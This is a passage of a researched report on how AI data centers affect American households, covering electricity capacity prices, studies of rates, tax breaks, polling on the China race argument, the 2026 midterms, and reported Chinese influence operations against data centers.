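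But new demand can also lower rates, because most of the cost of wires and substations doesn't depend on how much power they carry. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $600 million a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so its fixed costs are 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A proposed data center would use another 2 billion.

| What happens | Fixed cost in the shared rate | Kilowatt-hours sharing it | Cost per kilowatt-hour | Change for a home using 900 a month |
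|---|---|---|---|---|
| The existing equipment is enough | $600 million | 12 billion | 5.0 cents | –$9.00 |
| New equipment costs $180 million a year, and everyone shares it | $780 million | 12 billion | 6.5 cents | +$4.50 |
| The data center pays the $180 million itself, and nothing else | $600 million | 10 billion | 6.0 cents | none |
| The utility builds the equipment, but the data center never opens | $780 million | 10 billion | 7.8 cents | +$16.20 |

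This utility could spend up to $120 million a year on new equipment before its other customers were worse off. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) reports that Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought minimum bills or long contracts from large new customers to protect other customers from that outcome.

### What happened to PJM's capacity price

An auction in December 2022 set PJM's capacity price for the year beginning in June 2024 at $28.92 per megawatt-day. By the next auction, in July 2024, AI had taken off and demand forecasts had jumped. The prices below come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator. The estimates for data centers come from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor.

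| Year beginning in June | Capacity price per megawatt-day | Total charge | Charge attributed to data centers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – | – |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

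The first jump in capacity prices, of $241 per megawatt-day, works out to about $7.30 a month for each kilowatt a home uses at peak times. A home that uses 2.2 kilowatts at peak would pay $16 a month more. *Projected data center growth spurs PJM capacity prices by factor of 10* (Kunkel, 2025), an IEEFA article, gives the same $16 estimate for an average Ohio home, without saying who made it, and $18 for western Maryland. In Washington, D.C., the city's consumer advocate attributed about $10 of a $21 monthly increase to capacity prices.

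These amounts cover the whole rise in the capacity price, from all causes. To find the part due to data centers, the monitor reran the 2025 auction without them. The actual charge was $9.3 billion, or 174 percent, higher than in the rerun, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2025). The $9.3 billion is 63 percent of the total charge, though Kunkel calls it 63 percent of the increase. Without data centers, the charge would still have been about $5.4 billion, more than twice the previous year's, so other causes also raised it.

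Sixty-three percent of Ohio's $16 is about $10 a month. A newer figure gives nearly the same result. From January to July 2026, data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale price through capacity charges, or 9 percent of that price, according to the monitor's figures in Utility Dive (2026). At that rate, a home using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9.40. Neither estimate includes what data centers add to energy prices or the cost of power lines.

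### How far to trust the monitor's figure

The monitor's estimate uses a model to attribute part of a known bill to data centers. The rerun assumes that owners would have offered the same plants at the same prices without data centers. Some might have closed plants if prices had stayed low, so the estimate may be somewhat high. The total charge also overstates what customers pay, because some suppliers own plants or hold contracts that shield them from the auction price (PJM, 2026).

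PJM and the governors of its states agreed to cap prices in four auctions, beginning with the one for 2026. Without the cap, customers would have paid $3.2 billion more for 2026 and $9.9 billion more for 2027, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The cap probably explains part of the decline in the data centers' share, since it limits how much any new demand can add to the total.

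Data centers that companies had not yet built accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in charges attributed to data centers for 2027, Utility Dive reports. If some of them never open, customers will still have paid for them. In November 2026, state consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removes data centers from the forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026).

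*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) blames PJM more than the data centers. The three rebuilt PJM's planning model for the research firm SemiAnalysis and estimate that the model's errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells research on data centers, so its customers may welcome this conclusion. It doesn't contradict the monitor's conclusion, though, because a badly designed auction would make each megawatt of new demand more expensive. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, also counts load growth, mainly from data centers, among several interacting causes.

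Some forecasts look too high. In *Building Data Centers Without Breaking PJM*, the environmental group NRDC expected data centers to cost an average family in the region around $70 extra a month by 2028. For a home that uses 2.2 kilowatts at peak, an increase that large would require a capacity price of more than $1,000 per megawatt-day, but the cap has held the 2028 price to $325.

Higher capacity payments are supposed to attract new power plants, but so far households have paid without getting the extra supply. Lahvis and colleagues found that investors face long waits for permits and equipment and doubt that high prices will last. PJM's two most recent auctions secured 5.6 percent less capacity than its target. Most of the extra money has therefore gone to the owners of existing plants.

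### The evidence that data centers lower bills

Watten and colleagues, who mostly work for EPRI, a research institute that utilities fund, studied the effect of data centers on electricity prices in each state from 2015 to 2024. They couldn't just compare states with many and few data centers, because developers may choose states where they expect cheap power. Instead, they used the length of the interstate highways that the government planned for each state in 1947, because fiber-optic cables tend to follow highways and data centers need fiber. Once population and the size of the economy are taken into account, the 1947 plan should have no other connection with today's electricity prices.

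One study estimates that doubling data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by 3.5 percent, or about $5 on a $150 monthly bill, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 12.1 percent. The estimate relies on a link between an old highway plan and data centers. That link was weaker than is ideal, though the method allows for this. From 2019 to 2024, when the link was stronger, the estimated fall was half as large. Because the highway plan never changes, the study also can't rule out that other long-standing differences between states in the same region explain the result.

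Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, found the opposite. They compared the arrival of data centers from 2010 to 2024 with utilities' prices and investments, and found that data centers raised residential rates by 2.1 percent, or about $3 on the same bill. The increase was smaller where utilities made better use of their equipment, as we would expect if spreading fixed costs helps limit rate increases.

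Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California found that doubling a utility's data center capacity was associated with a 0.62 percent increase in residential prices, or less than $1 a month. This association might arise because prices are higher in fast-growing areas for other reasons. Ryu and Hiatt's results appear in NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*, a think tank brief that attributes higher rates mainly to wind and solar power. They found no significant effect at investor-owned utilities, where Meeks and colleagues found the largest increases.

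Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states with growing electricity demand tended to have lower retail electricity prices between 2019 and 2024, according to AEI's *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*. E3 notes that PJM was an exception. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and its prices rose by about the national average over the same years.

| Estimate | Kind of evidence | Effect on households |
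|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues, 2015–2024 | Causal, if the highway method is sound | 3.5% lower rates per doubling |
| Meeks and colleagues, 2010–2024 | Causal, if the utilities are comparable | 2.1% higher rates |
| Ryu and Hiatt, 2015–2025 | Association | 0.62% higher rates per doubling |
| Monitoring Analytics, 2025 auction | Attribution by rerunning the auction | About $10 a month in Ohio |
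| Texas model, 2030 | Projection | 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour |

In the Texas model, 371 announced projects add about $16 to the monthly electricity bill of a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Texas has no capacity auction, and 68 percent of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices, according to *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026). Allowing new gas plants near the data centers would cut the increase to about $9. Excusing data centers from sharing the cost of power lines would raise it to almost $19.

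Timing probably explains most of the disagreement. The national studies mainly describe years when many grids had spare capacity, and PJM's high capacity prices reached customers only in June 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that their result could reverse if utilities can't build fast enough. They cite long waits for gas turbines, scarce transformers and stalled wind and solar projects. PJM already has a shortage, so its experience is a better guide to the next few years than the national average up to 2024.

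### What else is raising electricity bills

Wholesale power in PJM cost 49 percent more in 2025 than in 2024, according to Monitoring Analytics. Of the $27.15 increase per megawatt-hour, energy accounted for $16.69, capacity for $9.48 and transmission for $0.80. More expensive fuel explains almost 60 percent of the rise in energy prices, or roughly $10, about as much as capacity added.

California's average electricity prices rose nearly 40 percent between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfire costs, although the state added few data centers for its size. Nationally, electricity prices roughly kept up with inflation from 2019 to 2024, then outpaced it in 2025. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a review from Columbia University, attributes the price trend to causes that vary by region, such as strengthening the grid and repairing it after disasters,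 rather than to growing demand alone.

A family whose electricity bill rises can't tell how much of the increase comes from data centers. In New Jersey, average bills rose by 17 to 20 percent in 2025, and capacity prices were only part of the reason.

### Tax breaks, water and noise

Most states let data center owners buy servers without paying sales tax. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state's legislative auditors, estimated that Virginia's exemption was worth $928 million in fiscal 2023, or about $280 per household. That figure overstates the loss, because some companies would have built elsewhere without the exemption. The report calculated that the state got back about 48 cents in revenue for every dollar it gave up, which would leave a net cost of around $145 per household.

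Local governments often do much better than states, whose taxpayers can lose money on a data center that benefits the county around it. In the Virginia county with the most data centers, they provided almost a third of local revenue, which can pay for schools or keep property taxes down.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, or around 130 gallons per household. A typical family uses more than twice that in a day. But one large site that cools its computers by evaporating water can strain a small town's supply in a dry summer.

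Nobody has a good national figure for the noise or lost land caused by data centers. Their cooling fans run day and night, and the people who hear them may benefit no more from AI than people who live far away.

### Phones, computers and jobs

Data centers also compete with households for memory chips. AI processors need a kind of memory that takes up about three times as much factory capacity per unit of data as ordinary memory, so manufacturers that switch to it make much less ordinary memory for phones and computers. In December 2025 Micron said it would stop selling memory directly to consumers so that it could supply larger customers.

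The research firm IDC forecast in February 2026 that the average smartphone price would rise 14 percent that year, to about $523. A family buying two phones would pay around $130 more, though the average also rises when manufacturers stop making cheap models. When memory prices rose in the 1980s, computer companies knew a price floor was the cause and got rid of it. Today some of the biggest memory buyers are the companies building data centers, which have less reason to complain.

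The evidence on jobs is mixed, and it concerns the use of AI more than the construction of data centers, though people may not separate the two. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. Interest rates and earlier overhiring at technology companies could explain some of the gap, but it remained when the study compared workers within the same firms.

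*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no change in earnings or hours among Danish workers in exposed occupations and ruled out average effects of more than 1 percent. Its data ended in 2024, before AI systems could do long tasks by themselves. An average can also hide losses among people just starting out, so the two studies may both be right.

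A data center creates few permanent jobs for its size. Virginia's auditors found that a typical one employs about 50 people, while building it takes about 1,500 workers at the busiest point.

### What households get in return

The largest benefit for most people is the use of AI itself, often for free. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that Americans had gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024 beyond what they paid for it, or about $750 per household. They asked people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up these tools for a month. Such answers are rough, and only about 40 percent of adults in their survey used the tools.

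If that estimate is even half right, the average household gained more from AI than the $120 a year that data centers add to an electricity bill in PJM. But people who never use AI pay the higher bill too. The benefit doesn't depend on where data centers are, so each community would do better if they were built elsewhere.

### Which of these costs can people see?

The table runs from the most visible cost to the least.

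| Cost | Rough size | Do people notice it? | Can they trace it to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, lost land and strained water near a site | No good overall figure | Yes, often daily | Yes |
| Capacity charges in PJM | About $10 a month | Yes, in a higher bill | Partly, since fuel and repairs raise bills too |
| Lost jobs | Disputed | Yes, if they lose one | Sometimes, if the employer mentions AI |
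| Dearer phones and computers | Perhaps $65 a phone in 2026 | When they buy one | Rarely |
| New power lines | Small so far in PJM | Hardly | Rarely |
| State tax exemptions | About $145 a year in Virginia, after revenue gained | No | Only from audits and budget documents |

Virginia's tax exemption may cost a household more than PJM's capacity charges do, but the power bill is much more likely to provoke opposition. It comes every month, and PJM's market monitor now publishes an estimate of data centers' share of the capacity costs after each auction, which opponents can quote even though utilities don't print it on the bill. In March 2026 technology companies pledged to cover the costs their data centers create, but the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that PJM's current rules make this impossible because its auction buys power for data centers and homes together.

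## Is the race argument still persuading voters and the officials they elect?

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but when pollsters make them choose between beating China and protecting something closer to home, they usually choose the latter. In November 2026 voters sided against the data center industry on 40 of 41 local measures. President Trump still relies on the race argument, but governors of both parties have restricted data centers.

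### When people have to choose

The Rainey Center, a think tank that looks for ways to win support for data centers, tested the argument most directly in *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026). In July 2026 it matched nine arguments for data centers against one another in pairs, so an average argument would win half the time. Blue-collar jobs won 65 percent of its pairings and economic growth 60 percent, while the AI arms race won 40 percent. A warning about China storing Americans' data won 39 percent and did badly even among Republicans.

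The center concluded that its three national security arguments had come last. But the third was about everyday uses of data centers, which in an earlier version meant streaming television and storing email, so its connection to security is unclear.

Paired comparisons show which argument people prefer, but the losing argument may still persuade them. In May the Rainey Center had read voters eight similar arguments one at a time, and the arms race argument did nearly as well as the rest. The center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports that the share of voters who said it made them more supportive was 30 points larger than the share who said it made them less supportive, compared with 37 points for the best argument. These figures probably overstate the effect, because voters did not hear the other side. The center advises combining the China argument with economic ones rather than leading with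 it, though its published results cover each argument separately.

The race argument persuades far fewer voters when they weigh it against local concerns. The May poll included a warning that companies might build data centers in other countries, "including China", if the United States didn't build enough. Voters then chose between making it easier to build at home, even if that raised local electricity demand, and putting local concerns about electricity and water first, even if more data centers went overseas. Local concerns won by 48 percent to 28, and the gap had doubled since February. When voters ranked seven goals for data center policy, 10 percent put beating China first and 36 percent put it last.

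A June poll for the Center Square, a news service, found much the same. Beecher Local's *Poll* reports that 54 percent thought more data centers were not worth the strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29 percent thought they were important for national security and competing with China. Respondents had to choose between the two views, although someone could easily hold both. The pollster, Mike Noble, blamed supporters' poor messaging. That may be part of the reason, but the argument still lost when the Rainey Center worded it about as strongly as its supporters would.

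Other polls have asked people to weigh the race against safety. In a December 2025 *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. An earlier poll reported by TIME found that 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach". That approach included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people could have chosen it for national security reasons.

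Neither of those questions mentioned that the United States might lose its lead by being cautious. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that when the polling firm Change Research told people this in April 2026, a majority still wanted stricter rules. More Republicans supported the rules than opposed them. The race argument had its best result in September, when Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk from AI. Americans were split, though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Stricter rules are a milder step than slowing down, which may explain the difference. Politico also published its results a few days after Trump rejected the laboratories' call for a slowdown, when the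 case for staying ahead was in the news.

Later that month AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation and slightly fewer to competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

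| Poll | Who answered | What the race argument was up against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Care in managing AI's risks | Lost, about 2 in 10 to 8 in 10 |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules for AI | Lost to a majority |
| Rainey Center, May 2026 | 1,010 registered voters | Local electricity and water | Lost, 28% to 48% |
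| Center Square, June 2026 | 2,585 registered voters | Strain on local services | Lost, 29% to 54% |
| Rainey Center, July 2026 | 1,017 registered voters | Eight other arguments for data centers | Won 40% of pairings |
| Politico, September 2026 | Americans nationwide | Slowing down to reduce risk | Roughly even |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Other goals for AI policy | Slightly under half called it highly important |

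These polls differ in quality. AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, and Fox News draws names at random from voter files. The Center Square and the Rainey Center used online panels, and the Center Square's was open to volunteers. But the weaker polls found the same main result as the stronger ones, so polling method probably doesn't explain it.

### Where the argument keeps its hold

Few people reject the goal of leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that in the spring of 2025, 72 percent of adults rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10, and 37 percent rated it 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43 percent called it extremely or very important and 34 percent somewhat important. Because the two polls used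 different scales, comparing them doesn't show whether the goal has become less popular. Change Research also found majority support in 2025 for keeping the lead and for slowing China's progress. Most people seem to want the lead as long as the question doesn't mention its costs, much as they once wanted a space program.

The argument appeals most to Trump's supporters. In the Center Square poll, his voters rejected more data centers by only 44 percent to 41, while Kamala Harris's voters rejected them by 63 to 19. Republicans in the Rainey Center's May poll divided evenly, at 39 percent each, between building at home and putting local concerns first. Only people who called themselves very conservative preferred building, by 42 to 35. So the argument can roughly offset local concerns among Republicans, but even among them it rarely produces more support than opposition.

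Pew found that 56 percent of people aged 65 and over thought American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Older people vote more reliably, which may help explain why politicians value the race argument more than the public as a whole does.

Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans think China is ahead in AI and only 12 percent think the United States is, although the best American models are some months ahead. Believing that a rival is ahead should strengthen the race argument, as it did after Sputnik, but it doesn't seem to be helping much here. Perhaps that is because a third of people weren't sure who was ahead, or because some who think China is ahead doubt that a few more data centers would change that.

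Many people may not see AI as a way to beat China. A Fox News poll found that 38 percent thought AI helped American competitiveness with other countries and 32 percent thought it hurt, the only area in the poll where more people saw help than harm. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked how AI would affect "U.S. competition with China", people who expected a bad effect outnumbered those who expected a good one by 38 points. Some of the pessimists may have meant that AI would make the rivalry worse, not that the United States would lose it.

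### Is the electricity bill the reason?

Politico's first poll on data centers, in January 2026, suggests that people will pay very little for a local data center. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that support for one halved when the question added $10 a month to people's energy bills, and that opposition reached almost 60 percent at $50 a month. People's top concerns were higher electricity prices and blackouts, though those aged 18 to 24 worried more about jobs.

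A Harvard survey found instead that expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor in people's support for a local data center (Salata Institute, *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, 2026). In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how a large data center in their area would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, and whether they would support one. People who expected it to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support it than those who expected it to raise them, but the link with prices shrank by about half when the analysis accounted for their other beliefs.

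The finding is useful, but "quality of life" is vague. People may be counting their bills when they judge whether life will get worse, so the survey could understate how much prices matter. People who dislike a data center for any reason will probably also say it would make the area a worse place to live, in which case their dislike causes the belief. The survey is also a year old. Data centers then scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), below car factories and warehouses but well above petrochemical plants.

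Opposition to new data centers nearby has since risen quickly, from 49 percent in February and March 2026 to 61 percent in June and July, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Views of AI itself barely moved. In the spring, 42 percent expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 39 percent in the summer, and about two-thirds in both surveys thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Heavy users of AI were more hopeful about the technology than people who never used it, but about as opposed to a data center nearby.

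Opposition rose at least as much among Republicans as among Democrats. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) puts opposition in the spring at 38 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats. By the summer it had reached 54 percent and 69 percent. Each party's sample is small enough that the difference between the two increases could be chance, but greater concern about China clearly didn't keep Republicans from following the trend.

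Bills can't have risen enough in four months to explain this. PJM's capacity price rose by about a fifth in June, but that affects only 13 states. More likely, people were hearing more about data centers. In the Rainey Center's polls, the share of voters who were "very aware" of the building boom rose from 37 percent in February to 45 percent in May. Still, when a Heatmap poll published a week before the midterms found that more than 70 percent would oppose a data center in their area, the top reason was rising electricity prices.

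All of this fits the idea of a visible cost fairly well, as long as cost includes noise, land and traffic as well as money. Electricity bills give people across a region a reason to object, and people who live near a data center have several more. The polls rule out the simple explanation that people have turned against AI and oppose data centers as a result, because distrust of AI was already high before the jump in opposition and hardly changed during it.

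Some of the opposition to data centers is about Trump. Half of the people in Politico's January poll supported building more of them in the United States. When the question described a push by Trump to build them in order to develop AI, support fell from 49 to 28 percent among Harris voters and from 36 to 15 percent among people undecided about the midterms. That question mentioned both Trump and AI, so we can't tell which lowered support more.

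### The midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, and several winners had campaigned against data centers. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat on a plan that promised "no rate hikes". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers". *‘People really effing hate data centers’* (Gioino, 2026), whose title quotes El-Sayed, describes how candidates in both parties blamed data centers for people's electricity bills.

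The positions Republican candidates took may be better evidence than the election results. El-Sayed's opponent, Mike Rogers, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. So did both candidates for governor of Ohio, the Democrat Amy Acton, who won, and the Republican Vivek Ramaswamy. Byron Donalds, a Republican, proposed restrictions on data centers and was elected governor of Florida. Republican voters like the race argument most, and the Republican president makes it often, but these three Republicans presumably decided that it wouldn't protect them from opposition to data centers.

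Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centers and went against the industry on 40 of them, according to *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026). At least 14 Ohio municipalities passed bans or other restrictions, including one in Sunbury aimed at a planned Amazon site. Earlier votes had also gone against the industry. In April, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure on tax incentives for data centers, according to MultiState. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers by 86 percent to 14, according to *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (CP&DR, 2026).

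### What the votes can't tell us

None of these results shows that voters weighed the race with China and found it less important. Democrats were heading for a good year in any case. In late September voters preferred Democratic control of the House by 51 percent to 39, and only 34 percent approved of Trump's performance, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Voters told exit pollsters that the cost of living was a top issue, but that includes rent and groceries as well as electricity. A year earlier, after Democrats did well in states with rising power bills, Fortune (2025) noted that no exit polls showed whether people had data centers in mind.

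In races where both candidates promised a moratorium on data centers, such as Ohio's race for governor, voters could not use that vote to choose between limiting data centers and competing with China. Voters also disagreed about which party to trust with AI. Quinnipiac found the Democrats ahead on the issue by 42 percent to 29. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll two weeks earlier gave Republicans a small edge. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that when AP-NORC included "neither party" as an answer, 39 percent said they trusted neither to do a good job, more than chose either party.

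The ballot measures are clearer, because people were voting only on data centers. But a measure reaches the ballot only where someone has organized to put it there, so these 41 places are not typical. Voters can also reject a data center in their town and still want the country to beat China. If Sunbury keeps out one building, its residents avoid all of the noise and barely affect America's lead, because the company can build somewhere else. This is Mancur Olson's reasoning applied to a burden instead of a benefit. A town's vote therefore shows that its residents didn't want the building, but it is weak evidence of how they would vote on a national slowdown.

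### What governors did

Governors' decisions cover whole states, so they are a better test than local decisions of whether officials still accept the race argument. Before the midterms, New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, froze permits for new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, for up to a year. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, halted new connections to the power grid pending an audit. Both decisions are binding and take away permission to build, and both came while Trump was saying that the country had to win the race.

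Both measures are also limited. They are temporary, and Gioino points out that blocked projects may move to places that want them. Building trades unions oppose moratoriums because data centers provide a lot of construction work. Abbott's order may be more about keeping the grid reliable than about cost, and he can lift it when the audit is done.

Texas has among the most data centers of any state, and its governor is a Republican ally of the president. According to PBS, other governors who once pursued data centers have been changing their minds or toughening the rules. Governors are more accountable for electricity bills than a president is, because state regulators approve the rates.

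Trump seems to adapt the argument to his listeners. He has tied data centers to the race with China throughout his term, but when he explained why a mayor or governor should want one, he talked about jobs and taxes. He also said data centers needed "a little public relations help". The Rainey Center's results suggest that he was right to switch arguments.

Congress has done less. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced plans for a national moratorium on new data centers, which had little support as of June. The new Democratic majorities can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and use the budget, but Trump can veto any bill they pass. Gioino describes the party as caught between voters who want cheaper power and an industry that supports economic growth and that leaders of both parties have called central to competing with China. So the race argument still discourages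 Democrats in Washington from restricting the industry, even if it no longer wins them votes.

### The ratepayer pledge

On March 4, 2026, several major data center developers joined the White House in signing the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to pay the full cost of the new power generation their data centers need. The pledge is voluntary and has no legal enforcement mechanism. A company that breaks it risks bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger.

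In the Rainey Center's May poll, 56 percent of voters supported the pledge and 14 percent opposed it. The question described it as "requiring" companies to build their own power plants, although the pledge is voluntary. When a later question explained this, only 15 percent thought a voluntary pledge was enough, and 61 percent wanted Congress to turn it into law. Only 9 percent had already heard that companies had signed it.

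In making the pledge, the administration conceded that the race argument would not persuade households to bear the cost. It promised that they wouldn't have to pay, when it could have asked them to pay a little more to beat China. That was probably sensible politics, but it gives people a standard to hold the companies to. If Joseph Bowring, PJM's market monitor, is right that the grid's current rules make the promise impossible to keep, customers there will keep paying for data centers after the president told them they wouldn't.

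### Is China behind the opposition?

Some supporters of data centers think China is stirring up the opposition. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of the money was foreign. *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that House Republicans led by Brett Guthrie, chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote in June of "strong evidence" that influence campaigns linked to China were partly responsible. They asked the FBI director and the president's science advisers for a briefing. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party" (The Washington Times, 2026).

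The best evidence of a Chinese campaign against data centers comes from OpenAI, which banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and posed as Americans. They had ChatGPT produce comments and comic strips that blamed data centers for rising power costs, and apparently fake accounts posted these on X. Some of the posts were about a grid operator's capacity auction and used real reporting from a regional newspaper. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) concludes that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

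In 2022 China ran fake accounts that posed as Texans and encouraged opposition to rare earth processing plants in Texas and Oklahoma, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China. Given this precedent, it's reasonable to believe that someone in China wants to slow American data centers and has tried to.

The evidence that the campaign worked is very weak. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity", as quoted by Gizmodo. This finding is more believable because OpenAI is building data centers and would benefit if people blamed China for the protests. The timing doesn't fit well either. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the accounts were producing this material last winter, but Annenberg measured its 12-point jump between the spring and the summer.

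The claim of Chinese influence also rests on funding. Guthrie's letter cited reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power The Future, which describe funding relationships and similar messages but do not establish that a foreign government coordinated with any American campaign. The American Energy Institute counted more than $39 million from foreign billionaires, not from the Chinese government. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026), a review of the main claims by a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds some fringe American groups. Those groups have lately paid more attention to data centers and have helped to block them in one or two places, but this influence is too small to explain why a majority of the country opposes data centers.

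The opposition would not need foreign help either. The fake accounts mostly repeated news that people could read elsewhere. When asked whether he worried that China was funding the movement, Trump said, "No, I'm not worried about it."

His government has sounded more worried since. *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that in September the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein, a critic of the administration, reads the warning as aimed at opponents of AI. If officials do use it that way, they will be treating complaints about data centers as part of the race, and will no longer have to show that winning is worth the burden at home. That position will be hard to sustain when 54 percent of Republicans oppose a data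 center in their own area.

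## How far do the older programs predict what will happen with AI?

The older programs give only a rough idea of when support for AI will give way. If Washington followed the pattern of Apollo and synthetic fuels, it would make its first binding cut to the AI build-out between late 2026 and early 2031. That range moves by about two years depending on when we think the race started, and by six years or more if we compare AI with programs that, like AI, didn't need yearly funding. The record is a better guide to which kinds of support will go first, and many towns have already withdrawn theirs.

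### Three forecasts

One forecast is that the race argument is already fading. In February 2026 the foreign policy scholar Rebecca Lissner wrote that national security arguments were "unlikely to resonate" with people who had lost middle-class jobs or were struggling to pay their power bills. Late in 2025 Lissner brought together more than 300 Americans from 29 states to discuss foreign policy, and found that they wanted to talk about AI. Many accepted that it added to American power but worried more about the harm to their families and towns. Lissner makes this forecast despite believing that the race with China is real and hugely important.

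By August, Republicans and AI executives were privately saying they couldn't find a message that would change opinion fast enough, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The conservative Washington Examiner's *Blaming China won’t save the Republican Party from an anti-AI voter revolt* suggests that the problem may be the product rather than how companies sell it. The best precedents are the price floor on memory chips and the supersonic airliner. Both imposed burdens that people could easily recognize, and opponents ended both programs.

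The lasting power of the national security argument for AI is more often assumed than predicted. Trump seemed to assume it in May 2026, when he postponed an order on government review of new AI models because the United States was leading China and he wanted nothing to get in the way. He signed a weaker version on June 2. Some of the best evidence that the argument will last comes from Ferguson (2026), a historian who wants the race to end. Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reports Anthropic's estimate that others would match its Mythos model within six to 18 months. Mythos had found security holes in widely used software, one of them 27 years old. If rivals keep catching up at that speed, foreign countries will have the capabilities that frighten Americans in their own best model about a year later, and officials will have a new threat to cite.

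The last forecast is that it hardly matters whether the national security argument lasts, because private companies are paying and don't need to persuade voters. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* that for these companies a blocked permit is "a routing problem, not a stop sign". Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began weeks later. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted 7 to 0 against a project linked to Amazon, but the project went ahead through the county and a state utility approval, according to the website State of AI.

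These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Lissner is writing about voters and Lichtenberg about construction. Companies could well keep building for years after most voters have stopped listening to the national security argument.

### Money that Congress doesn't vote on

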